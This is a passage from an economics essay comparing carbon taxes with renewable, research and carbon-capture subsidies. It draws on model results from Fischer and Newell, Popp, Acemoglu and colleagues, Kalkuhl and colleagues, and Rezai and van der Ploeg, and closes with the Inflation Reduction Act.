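The performance standard limits average emissions per kWh, and generators above the limit must buy credits from those below it. This works like an emissions price of $9.50 per ton whose revenue is returned to generators in proportion to their output. Generation still shifts from coal to gas, but the refund keeps electricity cheap, so the standard gives consumers no reason to use less.

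The fossil power tax adds 0.83 cents to every kWh from coal or gas, which makes consumers use less electricity but gives no one a reason to choose gas over coal. Of the policies considered here, it is the closest counterpart to a compute tax.

The quota requires renewables to supply 6.0 percent of power in the first period and 9.6 percent in the second. Fossil generators meet it by buying certificates from renewable generators. In effect, they pay a tax of about 0.1 cents per kWh that funds a renewables subsidy of 1.2 cents. The quota costs less than the pure subsidy mainly because electricity prices fall less. The research subsidy, which pays 88 percent of companies' research costs, does worst because almost all of the emissions cut must come in the second period.

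The emissions price costs society $0.24 billion a year and the renewables subsidy $0.58 billion. Both sums are small compared with what consumers and the government gain or lose. The emissions price costs consumers $15.5 billion a year and brings the government $16.4 billion. The subsidy saves consumers $6.4 billion and costs the government $4.8 billion. A government that worries about electricity bills may therefore prefer the subsidy, even though it costs society more.

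The model assumes that raising public money costs nothing. At the Norwegian figure of 20 cents per dollar, raising $4.8 billion would cost another $0.96 billion. The total cost of the subsidy would then be about $1.5 billion, more than six times the cost of the emissions price, even if the revenue from the emissions price brought no benefit.

### Why a combination does better

An emissions price alone would still leave companies doing too little research and producing too little renewable power early on. The best combination uses a separate policy for each problem. The government pays half the cost of research, which matches the half of its value that companies cannot capture. It also pays 0.3 cents per kWh for renewable power in the first period to reward learning. The emissions price needed for the same 4.8 percent cut then falls from $7 to $4.50 per ton.

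This combination leaves society $0.04 billion a year better off, not counting the climate benefit, whereas the emissions price alone leaves it $0.24 billion a year worse off. Most of the improvement comes from the research subsidy, because the extra research is worth more than it costs even if emissions do no harm.

But the subsidies account for little of the reduction in emissions. Without the emissions price, the research subsidy would cut emissions by only 1.4 percent and the learning subsidy by 0.3 percent. The learning subsidy is also much smaller than the 1.9 cents per kWh that Fischer and Newell report the US government was paying at the time. In this model, spillovers from experience can justify some support for renewable power, but not as much as the government was paying.

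### When the ranking changes

Fischer and Newell reran the model under different assumptions. The emissions price remained the cheapest single policy, or tied for cheapest, but the cost of the other policies relative to it changed considerably.

| Assumption | Performance standard | Fossil power tax | Renewables quota | Renewables subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 1.41 | 1.61 | 2.04 | 2.47 |
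| Demand elasticity of −0.5 | 2.05 | 1.49 | 2.60 | 4.12 |
| Fixed demand | 1.00 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Constant cost of gas power | 1.50 | 3.32 | 4.17 | 4.83 |
| More productive research | 1.27 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 1.73 |

When demand is fixed, a lower electricity price does no damage, and the subsidy's multiple falls to 1.55. The fossil tax and the quota have the same multiple, since all three policies now work only by raising what renewable generators earn relative to fossil ones. With fixed demand, a subsidy recovered the whole first-best gain in the simple model of a harmful good and a perfect substitute. The subsidy falls short here because it treats the two harmful goods, coal and gas, alike. The remaining 55 percent is the cost of failing to favour gas over coal.

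That cost is much larger if gas generators can expand or contract without any change in their cost per kWh. Extra renewable power then displaces only gas, not coal, so each kWh avoids 0.42 kg of CO2, while the emissions price can replace coal with gas more cheaply. The subsidy's cost rises to 4.83 times that of the emissions price, and even the fossil tax costs over three times as much.

More recent evidence suggests that ignoring the difference between coal and gas need not matter much. Borenstein and Kellogg (2022), in *Carbon Pricing, Clean Electricity Standards, and Clean Electricity Subsidies*, used 2019 data to simulate the closure of US fossil-fuel plants under a carbon tax and under a clean electricity standard, a quota that treats all fossil fuels alike. When both policies removed fossil power at the same pace, emissions were only 2.2 percent higher under the standard. A standard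 first closes the plants that are most expensive to run, and at 2019 fuel prices these were largely the plants that a carbon tax would also have closed first. The difference was substantially larger when gas was much more expensive.

Stock and Stuart (2021), in *Robust Decarbonization of the US Power Sector*, find that a standard requiring 90 percent clean power does not reliably cut emissions deeply by 2035, because coal can supply the remaining 10 percent. A standard that gives gas partial credit for being cleaner than coal can avoid this problem.

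Borenstein and Kellogg also question whether cheap electricity is a disadvantage, because utilities already overcharge for it, and an emissions price adds to the overcharging while a subsidy offsets it. They conclude that this could considerably weaken or even reverse the usual advantage of carbon pricing. Fischer and Newell assume that electricity sells at cost, so their multiples leave this effect out.

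Renewable power is also much cheaper than it was in 2008. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, describes the fall in clean energy costs as dramatic. None of the alternative cases simply starts with cheaper renewables. The closest is the case with more productive research, where the subsidy's multiple falls to 1.73. The subsidy does better when renewable output responds strongly to price, because an emissions price would then rely more on renewables too, and a subsidy misses less by acting on renewables alone.

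However, the amount paid for power that companies would have produced anyway grows with the industry. With a subsidy of 1.4 cents, it is about $2 billion a year in the model's first period. It would be almost $12 billion a year if renewables already supplied 20 percent of electricity.

### The updated model

Fischer, Newell and Preonas (2013), in *Environmental and Technology Policy Options in the Electricity Sector*, updated the data and raised the target to a 20 percent cut in emissions. They separated solar power from more mature renewables such as wind, and let consumers in the model invest in efficient appliances and buildings. Without any policy, coal now supplied 42 percent of generation. The emissions price needed to reach the target starts at about $11 per ton and rises to about $25.

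The emissions price is still the cheapest single policy. The performance standard costs 11 percent more and the fossil tax less than 50 percent more, but the cost of the quota rises to 2.7 times that of the emissions price, and the cost of the renewables subsidy to about 5 times. One likely reason is that electricity use responds more to price in the long run, with an elasticity of −0.4, so the lower prices under a subsidy increase electricity use, and the policy's cost, by more.

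These figures are sensitive to the data and the target. In a later version with a target of 40 percent, the quota cost 1.65 times as much as the emissions price and the subsidy about 3 times as much, while the performance standard and fossil tax each cost less than 1 percent more. Solar output responded far more strongly to price in that version, which would favour the subsidy, but the target also changed, so it is hard to isolate the cause of the different results.

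The 2013 version also includes consumers who ignore 10 percent of the savings from efficient appliances. Including them widens the gap between the emissions price and the renewables subsidy, because cheap electricity gives them even less reason to buy such appliances.

Combining policies saves proportionally less than in the original model. With a 20 percent target and consumers who value efficiency correctly, the best combination costs 12 percent less than the emissions price alone. It again includes a 50 percent research subsidy, but it subsidises wind by only 0.33 cents per kWh and solar by 0.63 cents, and only in the first period. Fischer and colleagues also found that adding the best renewables quota to a cap on emissions would reduce costs by 1.5 percent. The quota would raise the renewable share in the second period from 11.6 to 12.1 percent, with a similarly small increase in the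 first.

### From cost multiples to recovered shares

A recovered share, unlike a cost multiple, compares each policy at its own best level, which for an expensive policy is usually a smaller cut.

In the earlier example of a harmful good and its substitute, the tax removed 80 units at a cost of 400. The subsidy would have to be about 14.3 to remove 80 units, and it would cost 714, or 1.79 times as much. Its gain would be 86, or 21 percent of the first-best gain, compared with 56 percent for the best subsidy.

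In that model, removing R units costs R²/(2a) with the tax and bR²/(2c²) with the subsidy. The cost multiple is therefore ab/c², which is one divided by the recovered share.

If the same rule held for electricity, a multiple of 2.47 would mean that the best renewables subsidy recovers about 40 percent of the gain from an emissions price. The updated model's multiples of 3 and 5 would mean 33 and 20 percent. These conversions are rough because the rule assumes that emissions are the only market failure. When there are also knowledge spillovers, the first best is the combination of policies, and an emissions price alone falls short of it.

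The rule fails badly for the research subsidy, whose multiple of 12.49 would imply a recovered share of 8 percent. The multiple is that high because meeting the emissions target requires a subsidy of 88 percent of research costs. At 50 percent, the subsidy raises welfare by $0.20 billion a year before counting any climate benefit.

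## Research subsidies without a carbon price

In the electricity ranking, the research subsidy came last because it had to meet a fixed emissions target on its own. Popp (2006), in *R&D Subsidies and Climate Policy*, removed that requirement. He looked for the carbon tax and the research subsidy that raise welfare most, counting the value of avoided climate damage, so his results give the recovered shares directly. The best tax alone recovers 95 percent of the gain from using both policies, and the best research subsidy alone recovers 11 percent.

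### Popp's model

Popp's model, ENTICE-BR, extends DICE, a model of the world economy and the climate, and covers 350 years from 1995. Capital, labour and energy produce output, burning fossil fuels warms the planet, and warming reduces output. The alternative to fossil fuels is a carbon-free source such as wind or solar power, which at first costs about four times as much. A few buyers choose it even at that price.

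Research can make energy use more efficient or make the carbon-free source cheaper. The world starts by spending $10 billion a year on efficiency research and $1 billion on research into the carbon-free source. Doubling the stock of knowledge about the carbon-free source cuts its price by about a quarter, but discoveries get harder to make as knowledge accumulates.

As in Fischer and Newell's model, the two market failures are unpriced emissions and knowledge spillovers. Popp bases the size of the spillovers on studies estimating that additional research returns 30 to 50 percent a year to society, compared with 7 to 15 percent for private investment. He therefore assumes that firms stop adding research when its return to society is still four times that of ordinary investment. A research subsidy pays for some of the research that firms would otherwise not do.

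Trained researchers are scarce, so subsidising energy research draws some of them away from other research. Popp had earlier estimated that about half of the energy research of the 1970s and 1980s came at the expense of other research, and he assumes the same here. Losing a dollar of other research does as much damage as losing four dollars of ordinary investment. A dollar of new energy research displaces 50 cents of other research, so it costs society the equivalent of two dollars of ordinary investment. The best subsidy therefore expands energy research only until its return falls to twice the ordinary return. If the government ignored the displaced research and kept going until the returns were equal, society would be worse off than with no policy.

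### Inventions that nobody adopts

The table compares each of four policies with having no policy. The research columns give the change in annual spending in 2055. The welfare gain is the present value of extra consumption over the 350 years, in 1990 dollars.

| Policy | Research on carbon-free energy | Research on efficiency | Welfare gain | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax and research subsidy | +43% | +27% | $2.43 trillion | 100% |
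| Carbon tax alone | +8% | +2% | $2.31 trillion | 95% |
| Best research subsidy alone | +43% | +27% | $0.27 trillion | 11% |
| Research subsidy that ignores the climate | +29% | +22% | $0.23 trillion | 9% |

The amount of research is the same in the first and third rows. Popp calculated how much research the combined policy would produce, then kept that amount and removed the tax. The gain fell by almost nine-tenths.

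The tax is modest, starting at about $3 per ton of CO2 in 2005 and reaching about $20 in 2105, when emissions are 15 percent lower than with no policy. It also raises the carbon-free share of energy by about five percentage points. The research subsidy alone changes either very little. Most of its gain would remain even if the government ignored the climate and corrected only for the value that inventors cannot capture. Taking the climate into account adds just $0.04 trillion.

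The earlier example of coal power, which costs $40 and does $30 of harm per unit, also shows why a lot of research can achieve little. Suppose that clean energy costs $80 and research cuts this to $60. Buyers who don't pay for the harm still choose coal, so the discovery has no effect. If the government charges $30 for the harm, coal costs buyers $70, so they switch and society saves $10 per unit. Before the discovery, the same charge would not have made them switch, because clean energy cost $80.

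Now suppose research cuts the cost of clean energy to $35. Buyers switch even without a carbon price. A research subsidy can therefore replace a carbon price if it makes the clean product cheaper than the dirty one, but buyers won't switch to a clean product that is better for society but still more expensive. In Popp's main case, extra research doesn't make the carbon-free source competitive.

Solar power shows that a clean technology can close a gap of this kind, although research subsidies were only part of the reason. Wagner (2020), in *Carbon Taxes Alone Aren’t Good Climate Policy*, reports that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 99 percent since the 1970s. Government-funded research improved the panels first, and from the 2000s the savings came increasingly from larger-scale production. Germany helped to expand the market by paying owners of solar panels more than €0.40 per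 kWh in 2010 and less than €0.15 by 2015. Those payments cost at least €500 per ton of CO2 if we count only the emissions they avoided at the time. Wagner defends them because they made solar power cheaper for everyone who bought it later.

Popp's 11 percent may be too high, since he assumes that the government chooses the right amount of research and raises the money at no extra cost. The figure also depends on his estimate of climate damage. If the damage is worse than he assumes, avoiding emissions is worth more, and the subsidy would probably recover an even smaller share because it prevents so few emissions.

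### When the subsidy does better

Popp changed his assumptions one or two at a time, and the assumption about displaced research most affected the comparison between the two policies. If new energy research displaces no other research, the subsidy alone raises welfare by more than the tax alone, because each extra dollar of energy research then costs society only a dollar and still earns a high return.

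Even so, emissions hardly change in this case. The extra welfare comes from higher output, because energy research makes the economy more productive. So a subsidy can recover a large share of the best achievable welfare while leaving most of the harm in place, if the research it pays for is valuable for other reasons.

Governments can reduce displacement by training more scientists, but this takes years. Until then, some of the subsidy goes into higher pay for existing researchers, as Popp notes, drawing on a study of tax breaks for research. He recommends against increasing research budgets rapidly.

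The subsidy also does better if energy research is unusually valuable. Supporters of the subsidy often argue that energy projects are too large, slow and uncertain for private firms. Popp models this by raising the social return on energy research to eight times the ordinary return and leaving other research at four times. The subsidy alone then gains $2.18 trillion, or 52 percent of the $4.21 trillion gained by using both policies, and the tax alone gains $2.49 trillion, or 59 percent. Doubling the return on all research changes the results much less, presumably because the displaced research is worth more too.

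Even when the clean alternative is cheaper, a research subsidy alone does much worse than a carbon tax. Popp considers a carbon-free source that starts at a third of its price in the main case, roughly 40 percent above the price of fossil energy, and is a closer substitute for fossil energy. This is probably nearer to today's market. In this case, extra research brings forward the date when clean energy can compete, and the best subsidy for clean research rises more than in any other test. But much of the switch would have happened without any policy, with the carbon-free source supplying 29 percent of energy in 2055 and 64 percent in 2105. A carbon tax raises those shares to 46 and 85 percent.

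Research subsidies can also make a strict climate policy cheaper. When Popp's model holds emissions at their 1995 level, adding a research subsidy cuts the carbon tax needed in 2005 by 14 percent. Emissions don't fall any further, though, because nobody has a reason to go below the limit.

### Research that builds on itself

Economists who study how profits steer research towards one technology or another (directed technical change) are more optimistic about research subsidies. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012), a fixed number of scientists choose each period between improving clean and dirty technology. An invention earns more if it improves a technology that is already productive and has a large market. Dirty technology starts ahead, so the scientists choose it, and their work puts it further ahead.

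A subsidy can reverse this. If it attracts the scientists to clean technology for long enough, that technology becomes the more profitable one to improve, and the subsidy can end. With every scientist working on clean technology, its productivity grows by 2 percent a year, so if it starts half as productive as dirty technology, it needs about 35 years to catch up. Waiting makes catching up harder, because dirty technology improves in the meantime. A ten-year delay in starting the best policy costs between 0.04 and 8.5 percent of consumption, depending on the assumptions.

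Redirecting research is not always enough, because better clean technology also makes the economy richer, and a richer economy uses more of both clean and dirty energy. Dirty energy use falls only if buyers readily switch to clean energy. In this model, a temporary research subsidy can prevent a climate disaster if the elasticity of substitution is above 1.5, meaning a 1 percent change in relative prices changes relative use by more than 1.5 percent. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues use values of 3 and 10. According to Wiskich's *Essays on modelling the economics of energy and the climate*, most estimates lie between 0.5 and 3, with higher values for electricity, so it is unclear whether energy as a whole meets the condition.

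The best policy combines a carbon tax with a research subsidy. Without the subsidy, the tax has to redirect research as well as cut emissions, and in one case it starts 40 times higher. Relying on the tax alone costs between 1.02 and 3.15 percent of consumption compared with the best combination. The share of welfare recovered would mean little here, because people in the model treat the harm from a disaster as unlimited. Any policy that prevents a disaster, including a research subsidy if substitution is easy enough, therefore recovers practically the whole gain.

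*Transition to Clean Technology* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016) fits a more detailed model to data on American energy firms from 1975 to 2004. In the model, clean and dirty versions of each product compete directly. Most clean inventions are small improvements on earlier clean ones, but about 4 percent overtake the best dirty version at once. In the best combination of policies, the research subsidy is highest in the first few decades, while the carbon tax rises to almost 90 percent over 130 years and then falls to zero. If the government can use only the tax, the tax rises above 300 percent and the loss relative to the best combination is 1.9 percent of consumption.

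Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues also test a subsidy without a tax. They set it at 43 percent, their estimate of existing American support for clean research, based on the federally funded share of research at clean and dirty firms. The loss is close to 100 percent of consumption. If doing nothing loses about as much, which seems likely, this subsidy recovers almost none of the best achievable gain, while the tax alone recovers about 98 percent.

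However, the 43 percent subsidy is not the best possible one, and it fails because it is too small to redirect research, so dirty technology keeps its lead and temperatures keep rising. Adding a 23 percent carbon tax to the same subsidy makes research switch to clean technology and reduces the loss to 1.2 percent. A larger subsidy might also make research switch without a tax. In a model like this, a small increase in the subsidy can raise its effect from very little to a great deal if it crosses the level needed to redirect research.

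The car industry provides evidence that research builds on itself. Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, studied car firms' patents in 80 countries. Firms with a history of clean inventions tended to produce more of them, and so did firms exposed to other inventors' clean work. Firms also shifted from dirty to clean inventions when fuel prices, including taxes, were higher. A carbon tax therefore encourages clean research, as a subsidy does, and also gives people a reason to use the results.

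### Why the models disagree

In all three models, a well-chosen carbon tax comes fairly close to the best combination of policies. The models differ mainly in what research can achieve without a carbon tax.

One reason is that the models differ in how quickly ideas run out. In Popp's model, each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so a subsidy produces less over time. In the other two, a successful invention improves the existing technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is. Clean technology can then overcome almost any disadvantage if research on it continues for long enough.

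The models also differ on what the new researchers would otherwise do. Popp assumes that half of the new energy research displaces valuable work in other fields, which reduces the subsidy's benefit. In the models of directed technical change, scientists who join clean research leave dirty research, which is the purpose of the subsidy. A subsidy for AI safety research could likewise draw people either from work on more powerful systems or from useful work elsewhere.

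Another reason, according to Wiskich, is whether a model includes the rest of the economy. Energy accounts for about 4 percent of output, so a tax that wastes a tenth of the value of energy reduces output by about 0.4 percent. In the 2012 model, all output comes from clean or dirty inputs, so the same distortion would reduce output by 10 percent. Leaving out everything except energy therefore exaggerates the cost of a carbon tax by a factor of about 25, without changing the damage from emissions. The same criticism probably applies to the 2016 model, where clean and dirty technologies also produce all output.

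To measure the effect, Wiskich added a non-energy sector to the 2012 model and compared the loss from using only the subsidy with the loss from using only the tax. A figure above one in the table means the loss is larger with the subsidy alone.

| Assumption | Loss from subsidy alone ÷ loss from tax alone |
|---|---|
| Central case | 3.3 |
| Energy is 5 percent of output instead of 4 | 1.9 |
| The best combination of policies begins in 2050 | 1.9 |
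| No subsidy money goes to badly chosen projects | 2.9 |
| No badly chosen projects, and energy is the whole economy | 0.05 |

When the non-energy sector is included, the subsidy loses about three times as much welfare as the tax. Without that sector, the subsidy loses a twentieth as much. Wiskich finds the same pattern in earlier studies, where two models that favoured subsidies left the sector out and one that strongly favoured taxes included it.

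The tax does better than the subsidy in most of the 46 cases that Wiskich tests. In the central case, the best combination of the two starts with a tax of $60 per ton of CO2. Used alone, the tax has to start at $143 to attract enough clean research, so its costs come early. Relying on a subsidy instead leads to more climate damage later. The subsidy therefore looks better if the government gives less weight to the future, or if it expects to introduce a carbon tax within a few decades. If the best combination begins in 2050, a subsidy is the better policy until then in many of the cases.

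### Subsidising use instead of research

A government can also encourage research indirectly, by subsidising the use of clean energy. Boehl and Budianto (2026), in *The Political Economy of Climate Policies*, compare such a subsidy with a carbon tax that cuts dirty energy by the same amount. Because the subsidy pays firms to use green energy, it avoids the problem of inventions that nobody adopts. The larger market also makes new green technologies more profitable, so research grows much more than under the tax.

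Welfare is at first lower under the subsidy than under a carbon tax. Households pay higher taxes to fund the subsidy, and the extra investment in research leaves less for them to consume. Poorer households lose the most, while the wealthiest tenth gain because they own shares in energy companies. After about ten years, cheaper green energy makes welfare higher under the subsidy, and it stays higher.

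This result is more favourable to subsidies than Popp's or Wiskich's. One likely reason is that only green energy has a research sector in the model, so green research cannot take scientists from other valuable research. When Popp made a similar assumption, his research subsidy also did better than the tax.

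## Renewable subsidies as a lasting replacement for a carbon price

A government that never introduces a carbon price could instead subsidise the use of renewable energy indefinitely. Two global models differ widely on how well this would work. Kalkuhl, Edenhofer and Lessmann (2013), in *Renewable energy subsidies*, find that relying on the subsidy multiplies the cost of meeting a climate target. Rezai and van der Ploeg (2016), in *Second-Best Renewable Subsidies to De-carbonize the Economy*, find that a subsidy can do almost as well as the best policy if the government can commit itself decades ahead.

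### How fuel owners respond

Both models include owners of coal, oil and gas who choose when to extract their fuel. Their price covers extraction costs plus a scarcity rent, which compensates them for having less cheap fuel to sell later. Because of this rent, they can cut prices a long way before they stop selling.

Suppose a unit of fuel costs $50 to extract and sells for $70, while the same energy from renewables costs $90. A subsidy of a little over $20 makes renewables cheaper than fuel at today's price, but fuel owners would cut their price to, say, $55 rather than sell nothing. To keep the fuel in the ground, the subsidy has to exceed $40. Buyers then pay less than $50 for energy that costs $90 to produce, so they use too much of it. A carbon tax of a little over $40 also keeps the fuel in the ground, but buyers pay $90.

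Owners also respond to policies that have not started yet. If they expect subsidised renewables to take their customers in 20 years, saving fuel for later becomes less attractive, so they lower their prices and sell more now. Economists call this the green paradox. In its weak form, emissions rise in the short run. In its strong form, the early emissions do so much damage that the policy leaves society worse off than it would be with no policy.

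### Meeting a fixed limit

In the model of Kalkuhl and colleagues, the government chooses the cheapest schedule of subsidies that keeps total emissions over time below a limit. The 2013 paper finds that costs rise "by a multiple" when subsidies permanently replace a carbon price, under a wide range of assumptions about extraction costs, renewable costs and how easily one kind of energy replaces another.

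A follow-up paper, *The Role of Carbon Capture and Sequestration Policies for Climate Change Mitigation* (Kalkuhl, Edenhofer and Lessmann, 2012 and 2014), adds carbon capture, which traps emissions at the power station and stores them underground. The 2012 version covers all energy and limits emissions to 450 billion tons of carbon, which gives roughly an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The 2014 version covers only electricity, with a limit of 150 billion tons. The table gives the cost of staying within each limit as a multiple of the cost under the best carbon price.

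| Policy | All energy (2012) | Electricity only (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Best carbon price | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Renewables subsidy, then a carbon price after 60 years | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Permanent subsidies for renewables and carbon capture | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Permanent renewables subsidy | 10.9 | 8.6 |

For all energy, the best carbon price costs the equivalent of a permanent 0.97 percent cut in consumption, while the permanent renewables subsidy costs the equivalent of about 10.6 percent. In the electricity version, the subsidy costs 6.9 to 12.8 times as much as the best carbon price, depending on the costs of coal and renewables.

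These multiples are much higher than the 2.5 to 5 that Fischer and colleagues found for American electricity, probably because the limit requires a much deeper cut. The all-energy model starts with 4,000 billion tons of carbon in the ground, and most of it has to stay there, so the subsidy never ends. It falls after an early period in which producers learn to make renewable energy more cheaply, then rises again to keep renewables competitive. Cheap energy raises economic output in the electricity model by up to 1.5 percent, but households consume less because their taxes fund the subsidy. These costs are probably underestimates, because taxes in the model don't discourage work or investment.

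A temporary subsidy costs less than a lasting one because a carbon price eventually replaces it in keeping fuel in the ground. Even a weak carbon price lowers the cost. If the government can charge 40 percent of the best carbon price, adding a renewables subsidy meets the electricity target at 2.2 times the minimum cost.

Another option is to make the subsidy pay for itself. *Renewable Energy Subsidies* (Kalkuhl, Edenhofer and Lessmann, 2011), an earlier version of the 2013 paper, includes two such revenue-neutral schemes, a carbon trust and a feed-in tariff, and finds that both cause only small welfare losses. A feed-in tariff guarantees renewable producers a high price, funded by charges on energy. Those charges stop energy from becoming too cheap, much as the renewables quota did in Fischer and Newell's model. Energy still costs less than under the best carbon price, and fuel owners lose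 less, which may make these schemes easier to pass.

### Subsidising carbon capture

A subsidy for carbon capture, a form of abatement, increases demand for fossil fuel and raises its price, which makes renewables more competitive, whereas a renewables subsidy lowers the price of fossil fuel.

Kalkuhl and colleagues prove that the capture subsidy works as well as a carbon tax under strict conditions, where the world eventually uses all its fossil fuel, captures emissions perfectly and stores them without leaks. Total fuel use is then fixed, and each ton of carbon is either captured or emitted, so paying for captured tons has the same effect as charging for emitted ones.

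With more realistic assumptions, the capture subsidy may fail to meet the limit. In the main case of the 2014 model, power stations capture 95 percent of their emissions, but the subsidy encourages so much fuel use that the remaining 5 percent is enough to exceed the limit. If coal is scarce, the same subsidy meets the limit at only 1.23 times the minimum cost.

### Small errors in the subsidy

A government that relies on a renewables subsidy also has to set it very accurately. Kalkuhl and colleagues find that a subsidy 2 percent below the right level raises total emissions by 8 percent in the electricity model and by 18 percent in the all-energy model. Errors in a carbon tax matter much less. Setting it 10 percent too low raises emissions from electricity by only 6 percent.

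Small errors in the subsidy have large effects because renewable energy gets cheaper as companies gain experience with it. If the subsidy is slightly too low, companies build and learn less, so renewables stay expensive and lose more customers to fossil fuel. A subsidy that is too high has the opposite effect and cuts emissions further than the target requires, at unnecessary cost.

These tests leave the error uncorrected for the whole period. A government that noticed emissions running above plan could raise the subsidy, so the overshoot might be smaller. It could also use a policy that fixes the quantity of renewable energy instead of its price. Kalkuhl, Edenhofer and Lessmann (2012), who study how economies become locked into inferior technologies, find that small errors seem to do less harm under quotas and feed-in tariffs than under plain subsidies. Under a quota, a mistaken estimate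 of costs changes what energy companies pay, but they still have to supply the required share.

### Weighing costs against benefits

The government in Rezai and van der Ploeg's model weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided, rather than meeting a fixed limit. Damage from warming rises to half of world output at 6°C. What renewable energy companies learn from experience spreads immediately to all their competitors, so the first-best policy combines a carbon tax with a renewables subsidy.

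The tax starts at $30 per ton of CO2 and peaks at $48. The subsidy starts at the equivalent of $95 and falls to zero by the end of the century, once there is nothing more to learn. The table compares this policy with a subsidy alone and with no policy. The welfare loss is a single sum covering all future years, expressed as a percentage of world GDP in 2010, the model's first year.

| Policy | Fossil fuel use ends | Carbon burned (billion tons) | Peak warming | Welfare loss | Recovered share |
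|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax and subsidy | 2041 | 320 | 2.1°C | 0% | 100% |
| Subsidy with commitment | 2040 | 345 | 2.2°C | 6% | 99% |
| Subsidy without commitment | 2083 | 1,080 | 3.5°C | 95% | 84% |
| No policy | 2177 | 2,500 | 5.1°C | 598% | 0% |

The paper's summary gives slightly higher figures for the subsidy with commitment, a loss of 7 percent and peak warming of up to 2.3°C.

Even without commitment, the subsidy recovers 84 percent of the best achievable gain, although the world still warms by 3.5°C. The share is this high because doing nothing is so disastrous in the model, where consumption falls by 17 percent during the 22nd century. When people care less about the distant future, doing nothing costs only 31 percent of a year's GDP, and the subsidy recovers 92 percent of the gain with commitment and 55 percent without it.

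If energy demand responds more strongly to price, the loss with commitment almost doubles, to 11.4 percent, because a subsidy makes energy too cheap.

### Why a promise matters

Commitment here means the government can announce its subsidies decades in advance and everyone believes it will pay them. Fuel stays in the ground only if its owners never find it profitable to extract. A subsidy that lasts one year might only delay extraction, so the policy works best if later governments continue it.

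If a government can commit, it promises a subsidy larger than the value of the learning. The subsidy peaks at the equivalent of about $139 per ton of CO2, compared with $98 for a government that cannot commit. The extra money makes up for the missing carbon tax and ends fossil fuel use four decades earlier.

Both subsidies cause a weak green paradox. Without commitment, fossil fuel use is at times as much as 28 percent higher than under no policy, because its owners expect to lose their market. Neither subsidy causes a strong green paradox, since the fuel left in the ground matters more than the early increase in emissions.

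The government also has a reason to break its promise. When it first sets the subsidy, it has to consider that a larger one would make owners sell more fuel in the meantime. After 25 years that fuel is gone, and raising the subsidy can no longer affect those sales. Rezai and van der Ploeg find that the government would then raise the subsidy by almost 10 percent, which would keep nearly 15 billion more tons of carbon in the ground. Owners who foresee this won't believe the original promise.

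The gap between losses of 6 and 95 percent may overstate the value of commitment. In the model, a government that cannot commit uses the subsidy only to pay for learning, never to hasten the end of fossil fuel. But a government that breaks its promise does use the subsidy to hasten that end, and welfare rises slightly. A government that cannot commit might therefore do better than it does in the model.

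In the model, however, the government breaks its promise only by offering a more generous subsidy than it announced. Real governments also cut subsidies, as the United States did in 2025. Companies that expect a cut may build fewer wind and solar farms, and fuel owners may keep their reserves for later.

Rezai and van der Ploeg suggest borrowing solutions from monetary policy, where governments faced a similar problem in promising low inflation. One proposal is an independent carbon bank legally required to keep warming below 2°C. This might protect the subsidy from political pressure, although the legislature that created the bank could also abolish it.

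### Why a fixed limit makes subsidies look worse

A recovered share counts the value of staying within the limit and a cost multiple does not, so the same subsidy can look very poor on one measure and reasonable on the other. In the all-energy model, the carbon price costs 0.97 percent of consumption and the permanent subsidy costs 10.6 percent. If staying within the limit is worth 20 percent of consumption, the net gains are about 19 and 9.4 percent, and the subsidy recovers 49 percent of the carbon price's net gain. If it is worth 12 percent, the share falls to 13 percent.

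If staying within the limit were worth only 5 percent, using the subsidy to do so would be worse than having no policy. A government that weighed costs against benefits could choose a smaller subsidy and accept more emissions. Under a fixed limit, it must pay for the last, most expensive part of the cut.

However, this does not explain most of the disagreement between the two models. With commitment, the subsidy in Rezai and van der Ploeg allows only 8 percent more emissions than the first-best policy, so it does not save money by abandoning the target. It loses 6 percent of a single year's GDP, while the permanent subsidy in the all-energy model costs an extra 9.6 percent of consumption every year. Commitment can't explain the difference either, because Kalkuhl and colleagues also assume the government keeps to its announced schedule.

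The models differ in at least two other ways that probably matter more. Rezai and van der Ploeg treat renewable energy as a perfect substitute for fossil fuel, so a large enough subsidy replaces fossil fuel entirely. In the follow-up papers by Kalkuhl and colleagues, the two are good but imperfect substitutes, so driving fossil fuel out of its last uses takes an enormous subsidy. Kalkuhl and colleagues also assume that companies already take the full benefit of learning into account. Their subsidy therefore corrects no market failure besides the unpriced damage from carbon, whereas much of the subsidy in Rezai and van der Ploeg's model would be worth paying even alongside a carbon tax.

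The two models also have conflicting implications for policy. Because small errors in the subsidy have large effects, a government should be ready to change it as it learns more about costs. But freedom to change the subsidy gives companies and fuel owners less reason to believe the government's promises. The government could address both problems by committing to a rule instead of a fixed schedule, such as one that raises the subsidy automatically whenever emissions exceed a published path. A carbon tax needs such a rule less, because errors in its rate affect emissions much less.

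## The Inflation Reduction Act: large subsidies and no carbon tax

The Inflation Reduction Act, which the United States adopted in August 2022, is the kind of policy these models describe, with large subsidies for clean energy and no general carbon price. Economists disagree about what it could achieve, and one study finds that such subsidies can even raise emissions. Congress cut back many of the subsidies less than three years later, so the Act also offers evidence on whether subsidies last longer than taxes.

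### What the law paid for

Most of the support came as tax credits. A company that opened a wind or solar farm and met wage and apprenticeship standards could claim about $27.50 per megawatt-hour (MWh) for the first ten years, or a share of the construction cost. Buyers of electric cars could claim up to $7,500. Companies that captured and stored CO2 could claim $85 per ton, or $180 if they took it directly from the air. Other credits supported batteries, existing nuclear plants, clean fuels, heat pumps, home insulation and factories that make clean-energy equipment.

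The law charged some oil and gas companies for methane emissions, but it put no price on CO2. State programmes priced only about 6 percent of US greenhouse gas emissions, while carbon prices covered 55 percent of emissions in the rest of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram, 2023, *Economic Implications of the Climate Provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act*).

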